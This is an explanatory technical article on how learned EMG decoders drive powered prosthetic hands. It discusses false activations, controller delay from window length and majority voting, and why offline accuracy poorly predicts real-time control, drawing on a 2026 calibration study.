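# Safety and reliability requirements for learned classifiers that drive powered prosthetic hands

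## How a learned decoder drives a prosthetic hand, and how it fails

A powered prosthetic hand is an artificial hand whose electric motors open and close the fingers and, in many models, turn the wrist. Most are controlled by muscles in the residual limb, the part of the arm that remains after an amputation or that a person was born with. When these muscles contract, they produce small voltages. Electrodes inside the socket, the sleeve that holds the prosthesis on the limb, record these voltages from the skin, a method called electromyography (EMG). In the conventional design, a fixed rule turns the signal into movement, with one muscle opening the hand and another closing it. Newer controllers contain a decoder, a program that learns from examples of muscle signals and then assigns a movement to each new stretch of signal. A decoder that picks one movement from a fixed list is a classifier.

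Suppose someone wearing a prosthetic hand is carrying a cup of hot coffee. The fingers are closed, the forearm is nearly relaxed, and the decoder should output "no movement". The wearer leans on a door, the forearm tenses, the decoder outputs "open" for a quarter of a second, and the cup falls. In *A Framework and Call to Action for the Future Development*, Eddy, Scheme and Bateman (2023) describe the results of such unintended commands in a prosthesis as catastrophic, giving a spilled hot drink and a broken egg as examples.

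This decoder may have an excellent error rate, with thousands of correct decisions before the bad one. Another decoder might err every few seconds but only twitch the wrist by a degree or two, which the wearer hardly notices or reverses. The damage depends on which movement the hand makes by mistake, what it is holding and how long the mistake lasts.

### Two ways of reading the muscles

The conventional method is direct control. *A state-based, proportional myoelectric control method* (Jiang, Lorrain and Farina, 2014) describes the usual commercial form. One pair of electrodes sits over the muscles that bend the wrist and another over the muscles that extend it. The hand moves in one direction when the signal from one pair passes its threshold, and back when the other signal does. The two signals can drive only one function at a time, so a wearer who wants to turn the wrist after closing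 the hand must switch the controller to the next function by tensing both muscle groups together, which is called co-contraction.

Franzke, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2019) interviewed 15 users and seven therapists in the Netherlands and Austria for *Users' and therapists' perceptions of myoelectric multi-function upper limb prostheses*, and nearly all of them described the switching as a major problem. Most users used only two or three of the functions their hands offered. One user would try a difficult contraction once or twice, but said "I won't do it a third time".

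Pattern recognition control removes the need to switch between movements. The decoder reads the pattern of activity across several electrodes, often eight, and each movement has its own pattern. The wearer makes the muscle contraction for "turn the wrist" and the wrist turns. Four of the users whom Franzke and colleagues interviewed had tried an experimental system of this kind for between 10 and 50 hours. All four found it faster and more natural when it worked, but less robust than their usual control. When the socket shifted or pressed on the skin, the hand could move by itself. One man who often carried sacks of potatoes found that the weight soon made control unreliable. Four people using one prototype is limited evidence, but the problem they describe is specific and mechanically plausible.

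Hands under direct control also move unpredictably. Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing unpredictability may be the key to improving performance*, tested 20 people with their own conventional hands, which could only open and close. Participants moved the arm between 45 degrees above and 45 degrees below the horizontal while trying not to activate the hand, and the researchers counted the times it moved anyway. They also counted responses in the wrong direction. These failures correlated with almost all the measures of arm movement and gaze in a separate grasping task, while skill at producing muscle signals correlated poorly with performance. A loose electrode can therefore open a hand even without a learned decoder. A decoder adds more movements that can be confused, and the wearer cannot inspect its rule for choosing between them, whereas a wearer using direct control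 can at least know that tensing one particular muscle closes the hand.

### From muscle to motor

In a typical system, when the user tries to close the hand, each electrode records the sum of many tiny electrical discharges from muscle fibres. These arrive at irregular intervals, so even a steady contraction produces a signal that looks like noise, and a single voltage reading carries almost no information about the intended movement. The decoder therefore classifies a short stretch of signal, called a window. *Real-Time and Offline Evaluation of Myoelectric Pattern Recognition* (Abbaspour, Naber and colleagues, 2021) used 200-millisecond windows at 1,000 readings a second, so each window held 200 readings per channel. A longer window makes the classification more accurate but adds to controller delay, the time from a change in the muscle signal to the matching command to the motors.

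The program then reduces each window to a few descriptive numbers, or features. Abbaspour and colleagues used the four most common ones:

- Mean absolute value is the average size of the signal, ignoring its sign. It rises when the muscle contracts.
- Zero crossings is the number of times the signal changes sign.
- Slope sign changes is the number of times the signal turns from rising to falling or back.
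- Waveform length is the total of all the steps up and down from one reading to the next.

For an example window with the readings 3, −1, 2 and −4, the mean absolute value is 2.5. The signal crosses zero three times and changes slope twice, and the waveform length is 4 + 3 + 6 = 13. Practical systems often ignore very small changes so that electrical noise does not inflate the counts. Abbaspour and colleagues used four channels and four features per channel, so each window became a list of 16 numbers.

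The classifier has to assign that list to a movement. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a simple and widely used method for doing so. From the training examples it computes the average feature list for each movement, μ, and one shared table of how the features vary around those averages, the covariance matrix Σ. A new window x then receives a score for every movement k:

score(k) = xᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + log pₖ

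Here pₖ is the assumed frequency of movement k. LDA picks the movement with the highest score, which is roughly the one whose average example lies nearest to the current muscle pattern, after allowing for features that vary a lot anyway. "No movement" is one of the options and is scored in the same way as the others. The basic method has no "none of these" option, so it assigns even a muscle pattern that matches nothing in the training examples to one of the listed movements, unless the designer adds rejection, a rule that discards low-confidence decisions.

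Patel, Castellini and colleagues (2018), in *A classification method for myoelectric control of hand prostheses*, show how a learned decoder can fail. They plotted one able-bodied person's muscle signals in two dimensions and drew the boundaries that LDA had placed between the movements. The region for pronation, the turning of the palm downwards, was a small closed triangle. When a person contracts harder, the amplitudes on all channels grow roughly in proportion, and the point on the plot moves outwards from the origin. Here it left the triangle and entered the region for "hand open", so a wearer who tried harder to turn the wrist would have opened the hand instead. The error came from LDA rather than from the electrodes or the wearer's effort. LDA had fitted the examples it was given, and its assumptions did not account for how muscle signals change in strong contractions.

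The class label fixes only the direction of movement. Speed usually comes from the strength of the signal. Hariri, Englehart and Scheme (2026), in *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?*, used this scheme to drive a cursor on a screen. They added up the mean absolute values of all channels to get an intensity m, and computed

speed = (m − low) / (high − low), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

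For the decoders fitted to an individual, the low threshold was 10% of the way from the weakest to the strongest intensity in that person's recordings of the movement, and the high threshold was 70% of the way. An intensity 40% of the way up therefore gives half speed. Some errors are harmless, because a false "open" when the muscles are almost inactive falls below the low threshold and doesn't move the hand. But the formula doesn't include the classifier's confidence, so a wrong label during a strong contraction moves the hand in the wrong direction at full speed.

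The decoder's command goes last to the motor. In most commercial prostheses the command sets a velocity, so "no movement" leaves the fingers where they are, and a closed hand keeps its grip while the wearer relaxes. *Myoelectric forearm prostheses* (Peerdeman, Boere and colleagues, 2011) describes a Dutch workshop where clinicians, researchers and engineers listed continued holding as a requirement for a hand that people would accept.

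### Three kinds of error

A false activation occurs when the decoder commands a movement although the user intended none. These errors are hard to avoid because the muscle patterns of common control gestures overlap with those of ordinary daily activities (*On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations*, 2024).

In a wrong movement, the decoder commands a different movement from the one the user intended, as when the hand opens in the example from Patel and colleagues.

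A missed command occurs when the user intends a movement but the hand does not make it. A participant in *The benefits of sensation on the experience of a hand* shook hands with his banker and could not let go, because the electrical stimulation that gave him a sense of touch interfered with the muscle signals. He asked the banker to wait, then relaxed his arm, and the hand opened.

A single accuracy figure combines all of these. The confusion matrix below gives invented results for two decoders tested on the same 1,000 windows. Each row shows what the user intended, and each column shows what the decoder put out.

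| Intended | A: none | A: open | A: close | B: none | B: open | B: close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No movement (600) | 598 | 1 | 1 | 565 | 30 | 5 |
| Open (200) | 24 | 176 | 0 | 2 | 195 | 3 |
| Close (200) | 24 | 0 | 176 | 2 | 8 | 190 |

Both decoders label 950 of 1,000 windows correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Decoder A makes 48 of its 50 errors by missing commands, so it will feel sluggish. Decoder B misses only four commands, but it produces 35 false activations and 11 wrong movements. Thirty of the false activations open a hand that should have kept still, which makes decoder B unsafe for carrying something like a cup of coffee.

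One remedy is to weight the errors differently. In training one of their decoders, Hariri and colleagues counted a missed command once, a wrong movement twice and a false activation four times. With those weights, decoder A scores 56 penalty points and decoder B scores 166. The weights are a designer's judgement, not a measurement of harm, and no fixed set can suit every moment: if the prosthetic fingers have closed on a child's hand, a missed "open" command is the dangerous error.

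Real data also show that users with the same error rate can differ in how often they lose their grip. Jiang and colleagues asked participants to hold a virtual object on a screen with a steady force. They recorded trials with an "open" output separately, reasoning that a stray wrist rotation does less harm than a lost grip. Two able-bodied participants had outputs other than "close" in 17% of their trials, but one lost the grip in 6% of trials and the other never did. The one participant with a limb deficiency had stray outputs in 14% of trials, well above the able-bodied average of 5%, but also never lost the grip.

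### Forty decisions a second

Even a small error rate produces many wrong decisions when the decoder runs continuously. Hariri and colleagues moved the 200-millisecond window forward by 25 milliseconds at a time, which gives 40 decisions a second. If 5% are wrong, the decoder makes two wrong decisions a second, or 57,600 in eight hours of continuous use. *Control Strategies and Performance Assessment of Upper-Limb TMR Prostheses*, a review of work with people whose surgeons had rerouted arm nerves to new muscles, cites one study in which the average error was higher than 5%, at 13.4% before a period of home use and 8.3% after it.

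Deciding less often does not by itself reduce the time the hand spends under a wrong command. A decoder with a 5% error rate makes two errors a second if it decides every 25 milliseconds. If it decides every 50 milliseconds, it makes one error a second, but each error lasts twice as long. Either way, the hand is under a wrong command for three seconds in every minute. The effect on the wearer depends on how those three seconds are distributed.

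If a prosthetic hand's fingers have a top speed of 100 millimetres per second, an isolated wrong decision lasting 25 milliseconds can move them 2.5 millimetres at most. In practice, the motor has hardly begun to turn before the next, correct command arrives, and the wearer sees a tremor. Eight wrong decisions in a row last 200 milliseconds and can move the fingers 20 millimetres, which is enough to release a cup.

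One should expect errors to come in runs, because successive windows overlap by 175 of their 200 milliseconds and so share most of their data. If the socket knocks an electrode for a few milliseconds, the disturbance appears in about eight windows and can spoil all of them. In *Influence of the training set on the accuracy of surface EMG classification* (2011), Lorrain, Jiang and Farina found that most errors occurred at the beginning and end of contractions, when the person was close to rest. These are the moments when a hand takes hold of an object or should stop squeezing it.

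Simple filters remove scattered errors well but handle runs of errors badly. Majority voting, one of the options in the research software *BioPatRec*, outputs the most frequent movement among the last few decisions. If errors were independent, a vote over five decisions would cut a 5% error rate to about 0.1%, or from two errors a second to about one every 20 seconds. But a run of eight errors would still get through, and voting delays every intended change of movement. *A Decision-Based Velocity Ramp for Minimizing the Effect of Misclassifications* (Simon, Hargrove and colleagues, 2011) describes a different method, which slows the prosthesis after each change of decision so that a short run of errors moves it less. This also makes the prosthesis somewhat less responsive.

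### Calibration and the user's part in the loop

The decoder learns from labelled muscle contractions recorded from the user during calibration. The user follows prompts, usually on a screen, but in *Prosthesis-Guided Training for Practical Use of Pattern Recognition Control of Prostheses*, Lock, Simon and colleagues proposed having the prosthesis perform the movements while the wearer follows along. Calibration can be brief. Jiang and colleagues, for example, recorded six two-second contractions for each of four movements, 48 seconds in all.

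The labels come from the prompts, not from the muscles. If the screen shows "close" and the user responds half a second late, the first windows contain a resting arm labeled "close". Abbaspour and colleagues cut 15% from each end of every recorded contraction to remove inactive periods. But errors during use are concentrated at the start and end of contractions, and a decoder trained only on steady contractions has few examples of those phases. Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept the onsets in their training data.

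Calibration also fits the decoder to one arm on one occasion. Sweat, a new arm position or a slight shift in the socket after the wearer takes it off and puts it back on can all change the signal, and the usual remedy is to calibrate again. In *User experience of controlling the DEKA Arm with EMG pattern recognition* (Resnik, Acluche and Klinger, 2018), a user of this motorised prosthetic arm said that he calibrated in one position, began his activities in another, and found that the arm's weight had changed the electrode contact. Both participants who answered the questionnaire in *Toward Cyborg*, a long-term clinical study, had to retrain their decoders often, which only one of them found a burden. Personal calibration is normal practice but not strictly necessary. When Hariri and colleagues tested decoders trained on 306 other people, sixteen able-bodied participants steered the cursor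 about as reliably as they did with decoders fitted to themselves.

A wearer can correct the decoder's errors while using the hand. If the wrist turns too far, the wearer sees this and turns it back. If a contraction fails to register, the wearer relaxes and tries again. Over weeks, a wearer can also learn to avoid an error that recurs in the same circumstances, for instance by contracting more gently when turning the wrist. Offline accuracy, the share of prerecorded signal windows that a decoder labels correctly, is a weak guide to how well someone can use the hand, partly because prerecorded signals contain none of these corrections.

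Corrections take time, so a wearer can correct a wrist that has drifted but cannot save a dropped cup, which falls about 20 centimetres in the first 0.2 seconds. A natural hand responds to a slipping object within 0.06 to 0.08 seconds, according to *Human-Inspired Reflex to Autonomously Prevent Slip of Grasped Objects*, because the skin senses the slip. Most prosthetic hands provide no such sensation, so the wearer has to see the cup move. Chadwell and colleagues discarded any reaction faster than 0.1 seconds as too early to be a response. After reacting, the wearer must produce a clean "close" contraction with an arm that has just tensed in alarm, then wait for enough of the contraction to fill the decoder's window and for the motor to reverse.

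## The experiments on how much delay a user can tolerate

Longer windows make a decoder more accurate because they average out random peaks and dips in the muscle signal. In a 50-millisecond window, these can make two different movements look alike. But when a wearer with a relaxed forearm tries to open the hand, a long window still contains mostly resting signal. The decoder keeps outputting "no movement" until the window contains enough of the new contraction, so the hand opens late.

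In 2005 engineers still disagreed about how much delay was acceptable. According to *The Effect of Controller Delay on Box and Block Test Performance* (Farrell, Weir and Heckathorne, 2005), Childress and Weir wanted to keep delays below 50 milliseconds so that users would not notice them. Another group stated that users could not perceive delays as long as 300 milliseconds, and considered such delays acceptable for controlling a prosthesis. Nobody had objectively measured how either delay affected what people could do with the hand.

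### Moving blocks with a delayed hand

*The Optimal Controller Delay for Myoelectric Prostheses* (Farrell and Weir, 2007) tested how delay affected 20 able-bodied people operating a prosthetic hand adapted for users with intact limbs. They took the Box and Block Test, in which a person moves as many small blocks as possible over a partition in one minute, one at a time. The experiment used seven delays, from almost zero to 300 milliseconds, and two hand speeds.

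Performance fell linearly as the delay grew. Farrell and Weir put the optimal delay at about 100 milliseconds for a fast hand and 125 milliseconds for a slower one. The difference makes sense because a slow hand takes longer to close on an object, so another 25 milliseconds is a smaller share of the total grasp time.

The "optimal" delay that Farrell and Weir sought was the longest one a designer could use for collecting and analysing signal without a substantial loss of performance. If performance falls in a straight line as delay increases, the best delay for the user is zero. A straight line also has no threshold below which delay is harmless, so the recommended figures depend on how large a loss counts as substantial. A larger group of participants might have revealed a reliable loss at shorter delays. Scores on the test also depend on speed, so they provide little evidence about whether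 someone could stop squeezing a paper cup in time.

### How window, step and vote add up

A designer sets the controller delay only indirectly, through several other choices. In *Analysis Window Induced Controller Delay for Multifunctional Prostheses*, Farrell and Weir (2008) separated these into the length of the window (T), the step from one window to the next (s), the processing time after each window closes (p) and the number of decisions in any majority vote (n). They worked out how each choice affects the maximum delay and the range of delays. Calculating the average delay from the same quantities also requires assuming that the decoder changes its decision once the new signal fills half the window.

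Suppose the muscle signal changes at time zero. The new signal fills half the window after T/2. The decoder decides only once per step, so it may reach its next decision at once or only after a full step, and on average this adds s/2. Then comes the processing:

average delay = T/2 + s/2 + p

A 200-millisecond window with 25-millisecond steps gives a delay of 100 + 12.5 = 112.5 milliseconds, excluding processing. Adding 10 milliseconds for processing brings the total to 122.5 milliseconds, which is just within the recommendation for a slow hand and somewhat over the one for a fast hand.

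A majority vote over five decisions changes its output only when three of the five favour the new movement. The first of these three has already arrived in the calculation above, so the vote waits for two more steps. For any odd number of decisions the formula becomes:

average delay = T/2 + n × s/2 + p

The same controller now takes 172.5 milliseconds, well beyond both recommendations. *On the identification of sensory information from mixed nerves*, a study of nerve signals, describes centred votes, which combine a decision with equal numbers of earlier and later ones. A centred vote over five decisions must wait for two later ones, so it adds the same 50 milliseconds.

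These are averages under a fairly favorable assumption. If the decoder needs a window filled entirely with new signal, the worst-case delay is 225 milliseconds without the vote and 275 with it, plus processing time in both cases. The delay in actual decoders will vary by movement, because a strong contraction can dominate a window long before filling half of it.

In the formula, voting and longer windows both add delay, so using more of one leaves less room for the other. A 100-millisecond window with a five-decision vote has the same average delay as a 200-millisecond window without one. Shorter steps reduce the delay a vote adds, but each step must last longer than the processing time, and a vote still does little to correct runs of errors.

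Voting adds a long delay when the steps between decisions are long. *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* describes a recent low-cost controller that uses 0.6-second windows, 0.4-second steps and a five-decision vote. The complete system changed command only 0.02 times a second, compared with 0.16 for its classifier alone. But the paper's formula, which counts the time needed to fill the entire vote, gives a delay of 2.2 seconds plus processing. The average delay, a more lenient measure, is still 1.3 seconds.

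| Controller | Window | Step | Decisions in vote | Average delay before processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 200 ms | 25 ms | no vote | 112.5 ms |
| Worked example with vote | 200 ms | 25 ms | 5 | 162.5 ms |
| Shorter window with vote | 100 ms | 25 ms | 5 | 112.5 ms |
| *Influence of the training set on the accuracy of surface EMG classification* | 125 ms | 31 ms | 6 | 172 ms |
| *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* | 600 ms | 400 ms | 5 | 1,300 ms |

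### Letting errors and delay change together

Extra delay brought participants no benefit in the block experiment, but in a real controller it allows a longer analysis window, which makes the decoder more accurate. *Determining the Optimal Window Length for Pattern Recognition-Based Myoelectric Control* (Smith, Hargrove and colleagues, 2011) therefore tested windows from 50 to 550 milliseconds, with either two or four EMG channels. Thirteen able-bodied people used the resulting decoders to steer a virtual arm into a series of target postures. The test was closed-loop, so participants could see and correct the decoder's errors.

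Longer windows reduced the error rate on recorded signals. In the closed-loop test, people did better with lower error rates and shorter delays. The best windows for this system were between 150 and 250 milliseconds long.

An intermediate window length works best because each added millisecond of signal removes fewer errors than the last, while each added millisecond of delay does about the same harm. The invented figures below assume that 20 milliseconds of delay do as much harm as one percentage point of error, and count half the window as delay.

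| Window | Delay penalty | Weak decoder: error | Weak decoder: total | Strong decoder: error | Strong decoder: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1.25 | 20 | 21.25 | 8 | 9.25 |
| 100 ms | 2.5 | 14 | 16.5 | 5 | **7.5** |
| 200 ms | 5 | 9 | **14** | 4 | 9 |
| 300 ms | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 400 ms | 10 | 7 | 17 | 3.25 | 13.25 |

The weak decoder works best with a 200-millisecond window and the strong one with a 100-millisecond window, because a longer window improves the strong decoder's accuracy less. A recommended window length therefore depends on the decoder, electrodes and task used in the study that produced it.

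The 2011 recommendation of 150 to 250 milliseconds refers to window length, whereas the 2007 figure of 100 to 125 milliseconds refers to delay, which explains most of the difference between them. With 25-millisecond steps, 10 milliseconds of processing and no vote, windows of 150 to 250 milliseconds produce average delays of about 98 to 148 milliseconds. The remaining gap at the upper end is to be expected, because longer windows also gave participants in the 2011 study fewer errors.

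A controller can vary the length of its window. In *Dual Window Pattern Recognition Classifier for Improved Partial-Hand Prosthesis Control*, Earley, Hargrove and Kuiken (2016) built a classifier for people who have lost part of the hand but can still move the wrist. It switches between long and short windows. *Adaptive Windowing Framework for Surface Electromyogram-Based Pattern Recognition System for Transradial Amputees* (2018) proposes lengthening the window only when no movement's probability reaches a set threshold, so that the controller responds quickly to clear contractions and more slowly to ambiguous ones.

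### Where the 300-millisecond limit comes from

Many engineering papers still quote an acceptable delay of 200 to 300 milliseconds. The upper figure comes from a claim, in the dispute that Farrell and colleagues described, that users cannot perceive a delay of 300 milliseconds. The group that made this claim had not commented on performance, but later papers repeated the figure as a design limit. *Influence of the training set on the accuracy of surface EMG classification* calls 300 milliseconds the generally assumed limit, and the nerve-signal study gives 175 to 300 milliseconds as the range a user would not notice.

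The claim that users cannot perceive a 300-millisecond delay is hard to believe as it stands. When Chadwell and colleagues asked prosthesis users to open or close a conventional hand as soon as a light came on, the hand typically began to move after about 310 milliseconds. Adding 300 milliseconds would nearly double that time. Perception is also the wrong test, because a delay can slow users down without their noticing it, and some delays they do notice cause little harm.

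Authors also apply the limit to different quantities. *Real-Time Hand Gesture Recognition Using Surface Electromyography and Machine Learning*, a review of 65 systems, defines controller delay as the full window length plus the analysis time. By that definition, the worked example without a vote has a delay of 210 milliseconds, not 122.5. The review lists 300, 500, 100 and 125 milliseconds as optimal delays from the literature. Some of the systems it covers were described as real-time with no delay reported, and the public summaries of learned controllers cleared in the United States give no delay figures either. *The Impact of Feature Extraction on Classification Accuracy* quotes an ideal delay of 100 to 125 milliseconds and, in the next sentence, a 320-millisecond window that users supposedly cannot perceive.

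The confusion can change the window a designer chooses. If 300 milliseconds is read as a limit on the window, the average delay is about 170 milliseconds, using the same step and processing time as before. Reading it as a limit on average delay could justify a window of 555 milliseconds, longer than any that Smith and colleagues tested. Studies on recorded signals have little need to decide which limit applies, because no user is waiting for the hand to move. *Deep learning–driven fine-resolution finger movement recognition from surface EMG signals* used a 400-millisecond window with 50% overlap because longer windows improve recognition of fine finger movements, and did not analyse the trade-off with delay. In live use, those settings would give an average delay of 300 milliseconds before any processing.

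### Newer decoders and delays measured in hardware

Faster computers and better networks have not removed the trade-off. In *ReactEMG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a transformer, a neural network that learns how the parts of a sequence relate to one another. They trained it to label every moment of an EMG recording with the intended gesture, without calibration for the individual user. They compared labels issued immediately with labels issued after another 0.25 seconds of signal, which they call lookahead.

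On Wang and colleagues' own recordings, made in several arm positions and during grasping tasks, waiting raised the share of correctly labelled moments only from 86% to 89%. It raised the share of correct transitions much more, from 36% to 52%. They count a transition as correct only if the decoder switches from the old gesture to the new one near the right time, without passing through a third, and then holds the new gesture until the next change. On a public dataset with six gestures, the improvement was smaller, from 70% to 74%.

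Lookahead therefore makes the output steadier, which matters for a hand that should keep its grip. But the score does not count most of the added delay. It allows a reaction period of one second centred on the labelled change, so a decoder that switches almost half a second late can still get full marks. Wang and colleagues describe the added latency as low, yet the lookahead alone is twice the delay that Farrell and Weir recommended for a slow hand. The tests used recorded data, and only a closed-loop test could show whether the steadier output is worth the delay. The network computes a label in under 5 milliseconds, but only on a graphics processor, which may be impractical in a wearable device.

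*Arduino-Based Myoelectric Control* reports delays measured on a working controller built around a cheap hobby circuit board. Direct control took 224 milliseconds to register a grasp and an LDA classifier took 262, so the learned decoder added only 38 milliseconds to an already long delay. The full wait from the first muscle activity was longer, because timing started only when the averaged signal reached 5% of the person's maximum.

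The user's muscle contraction also takes time. The decoder in *Intuitive real-time control strategy for high-density myoelectric hand prosthesis* responded within 116 milliseconds at most, but its users needed a median of 512 milliseconds to select a movement. One user with more experience averaged 270 milliseconds. For a beginner, practice may save more time than any change to the analysis window.

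The hand's mechanics add further delay. Chadwell and colleagues applied an artificial signal to the electrodes of 14 users' own conventional prostheses and recorded when the index finger began to move. The delay averaged between 109 and 116 milliseconds in most situations, but 240 milliseconds when a fully closed hand had to open. They attribute the difference to friction, play in the gears and slight bending of the metal fingers. The longer delay may protect a grip against very brief false "open" commands, which can end before the fingers part. It also makes a wearer wait about a quarter of a second to let go of something, even without a learned decoder.

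These figures are not directly comparable with the recommendation of 100 to 125 milliseconds, although Chadwell and colleagues compare them. They measured the delay from the electrode to the moving finger, while the recommendation covers only controller delay, which ends with the command to the motor. A hand's mechanical delay of 110 milliseconds therefore doesn't count toward the recommended limit for the decoder, but the user will feel the mechanical and controller delays combined.

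### From able-bodied participants to prosthesis users

The 2007 and 2011 experiments included no prosthesis users. Their basic finding, that delay makes control worse, very probably applies to prosthesis users too, because anyone whose hand responds late, with or without an amputation, has to correct it using old information. The exact figures are less certain to apply.

Laboratory studies with well-attached electrodes may underestimate how many errors a decoder has to deal with in daily life, and therefore the value of waiting a little longer, mainly because of the socket. When Chadwell and colleagues tested for unwanted activations, the hand moved by itself in 11 of 480 arm movements (2.3%) with the electrodes bandaged firmly to the skin, and in 56 of 480 (11.7%) with the electrodes in the participants' own sockets. A longer window helps only against brief disturbances, however, because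 if the socket shifts and stays shifted, the decoder gets more of the same misleading signal.

Experience could also affect how much delay a user can tolerate. The participants in that study had received their first myoelectric prosthesis an average of 20 years earlier, and people can learn to start a movement early if the delay is constant. A delay that varies between movements is presumably harder to learn, which is a reason to look at the range of delays as well as the average.

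Only one result from prosthesis users points the other way. In the same 14 hands, longer delays went with better performance on several measures, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that a slower response may suppress some unwanted movements. The result is weak evidence against the block experiment because nobody assigned the delays, the hands differed in other ways, and the delays varied by less than 20 milliseconds around their averages, except when opening a closed hand. With so many correlations tested on so few people, some would also appear by chance. Still, the suggested explanation is plausible for someone with a loose socket, who may be better off with a hand that responds slightly late than with one that opens on its own. Testing it would require imposing delays, as the 2007 experiment did, on prosthesis users wearing their own sockets.

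## Accuracy on recorded signals and control in real time

Participants in the delay experiments performed a task, such as moving blocks or posing a virtual arm, but much research on decoders involves no task. Researchers record muscle signals, train a decoder on part of the recording and report its offline accuracy on the rest. Lock, Englehart and Hudgins (2005), in *Real-Time Myoelectric Control in a Virtual Environment to Relate Usability vs. Accuracy*, tested whether offline accuracy was related to usability. Twelve people used a virtual limb to move clothes pins, and the preliminary results showed no strong relationship between accuracy and task scores.

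In October 2026, Hariri and colleagues published a much more detailed comparison. They tested whether a decoder trained on data from hundreds of other people still needs calibration. Calibration greatly raises offline accuracy, so their experiment also tests whether a large gain in offline accuracy gives the user better control.

### Nine decoders and one cursor

Sixteen able-bodied participants wore an armband with eight electrodes and used it to steer a cursor. Opening the hand, closing it and bending the wrist either way moved the cursor in four different directions, and relaxing stopped it.

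Each participant used nine decoders. Six were trained only on data from 306 other people. One of these six had ordinary training, and Hariri and colleagues changed one thing in each of the other five, such as cutting the start and end of every contraction out of the training data. The remaining three decoders used calibration recordings from the participant. One was trained on those recordings alone, with five repetitions of each gesture. The other two were copies of the ordinary uncalibrated decoder, fine-tuned (trained further) on one or five repetitions.

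Participants first practised for up to five minutes with the ordinary uncalibrated decoder. They then followed on-screen prompts to make each gesture six times, for three seconds each time. The first five repetitions supplied the calibration data, and the sixth tested the offline accuracy of all nine decoders. Participants then tried to reach 36 targets with each decoder, in random order and without knowing which one they were using. They had eight seconds per target and had to keep the cursor inside it for 0.75 seconds.

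The difficulty of the targets followed Fitts' law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954. According to this law, the time a person needs to reach a target rises in a straight line with an index of difficulty:

ID = log₂(A/W + 1)

Here A is the distance to the target and W is its width. The easy targets were 60 pixels wide and 600 pixels away, which gives a difficulty of log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. The hard ones were 24 pixels wide and 900 pixels away, which gives 5.27 bits. Movement times rose almost linearly with difficulty for every decoder, which suggests that participants were aiming at the targets rather than drifting into them. Dividing difficulty by movement time gives throughput, a measure in bits per second that combines speed and precision.

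The main outcome was completion rate, the share of targets that participants reached in time. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the cursor travelled. The cursor could move only horizontally or vertically, so the shortest possible route to a target at 45 degrees scores 71%. Stopping distance is how far the cursor moved past the edge of a target after first entering it.

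### Large differences offline, small ones in use

| Decoder | Offline accuracy | Completion rate | Path efficiency | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uncalibrated** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 71.3% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 10.3 px |
| Starts and ends of contractions removed | 72.7% | 72.7% | 64.2% | 9.0 px |
| Running adjustment to the user's signal level | 59.9% | 69.4% | 65.0% | 6.1 px |
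| Examples of each gesture grouped (prototype method) | 71.1% | 68.1% | 63.1% | 11.6 px |
| Examples of each gesture grouped (triplet method) | 73.1% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 7.7 px |
| Extra penalty for false activations | 71.2% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 6.7 px |
| **Calibrated** | | | | |
| Participant's own data only | 89.9% | 67.9% | 55.7% | 19.0 px |
| Fine-tuned on one repetition | 84.4% | 68.2% | 58.3% | 21.1 px |
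| Fine-tuned on five repetitions | 90.6% | 67.2% | 59.7% | 19.5 px |

The best calibrated decoder was 17.5 percentage points more accurate offline than the best uncalibrated one, yet participants reached slightly fewer targets with it. On average, the completion rate was 1.8 points higher with the uncalibrated decoders, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.76). But results varied a lot between participants, and based on the effect size that Hariri and colleagues report, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points in favour of calibration to about 11 points against it.

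With calibrated decoders, the cursor ran about 20 pixels past the edge of the target, almost the full width of a hard target, compared with 6 to 12 pixels with uncalibrated ones. A faster cursor could explain some of this difference, so Hariri and colleagues divided the stopping distance by the cursor's speed just before it entered the target. By this measure, the cursor overran by 0.15 seconds of travel with calibrated decoders and 0.05 seconds with uncalibrated ones. For a hand whose fingers close at 100 millimetres per second, the extra tenth of a second would mean 10 millimetres of unwanted squeezing. The experiment involved no hand, so this figure only gives an idea of the scale.

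When participants reached the target, they did so about 0.15 seconds faster with calibrated decoders, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Hariri and colleagues compared the nine decoders' rankings by offline accuracy and by completion rate, using a rank correlation that is 1 if two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation across decoders was −0.27, well within the range of chance. When calculated separately for each participant, the median correlation was +0.08. People with higher offline accuracy did not reliably complete more targets either (+0.16).

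Higher offline accuracy was associated with worse overall cursor path quality in 15 of 16 participants. Calibration, or something that came with it, rather than accuracy itself, made the paths worse. Once the analysis accounted for whether a decoder was calibrated, a 10-point rise in accuracy made practically no difference to path quality.

One of the uncalibrated decoders suggests how a change can help the user without affecting offline accuracy at all. During training, a network adjusts itself to reduce a penalty, or loss, for each window:

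loss = w × (−log p)

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and ordinary training sets the weight w to 1. For this decoder, Hariri and colleagues used the unequal weights from the opening section, ranging from 1 for a missed command to 4 for a false activation. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 and chooses another. The loss is 1.2 for a missed command but 4.8 for a false activation, so the network learns to leave rest only on stronger evidence. With these weights, offline accuracy was 71.2%, against 71.3% with ordinary training. Participants' completion rate was 5.7 percentage points higher, and the cursor overran by about a third less. The gain in completion rate was not significant after correction (p-value 0.10), so it needs confirmation in a larger group.

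### Does calibration make control worse?

Hariri and colleagues suggest that calibration fits a decoder to prompted contractions rather than to real-time control. During calibration, a participant sits in one posture and holds steady contractions on request, whereas someone chasing a target contracts harder, eases off and changes strategy. A decoder fitted closely to the first five prompted repetitions will do well on a nearly identical sixth, but it may perform badly when contractions vary in these ways. A decoder trained on 306 people cannot rely on one person's habits in one sitting, so it has to use features of the signal that hold more generally.

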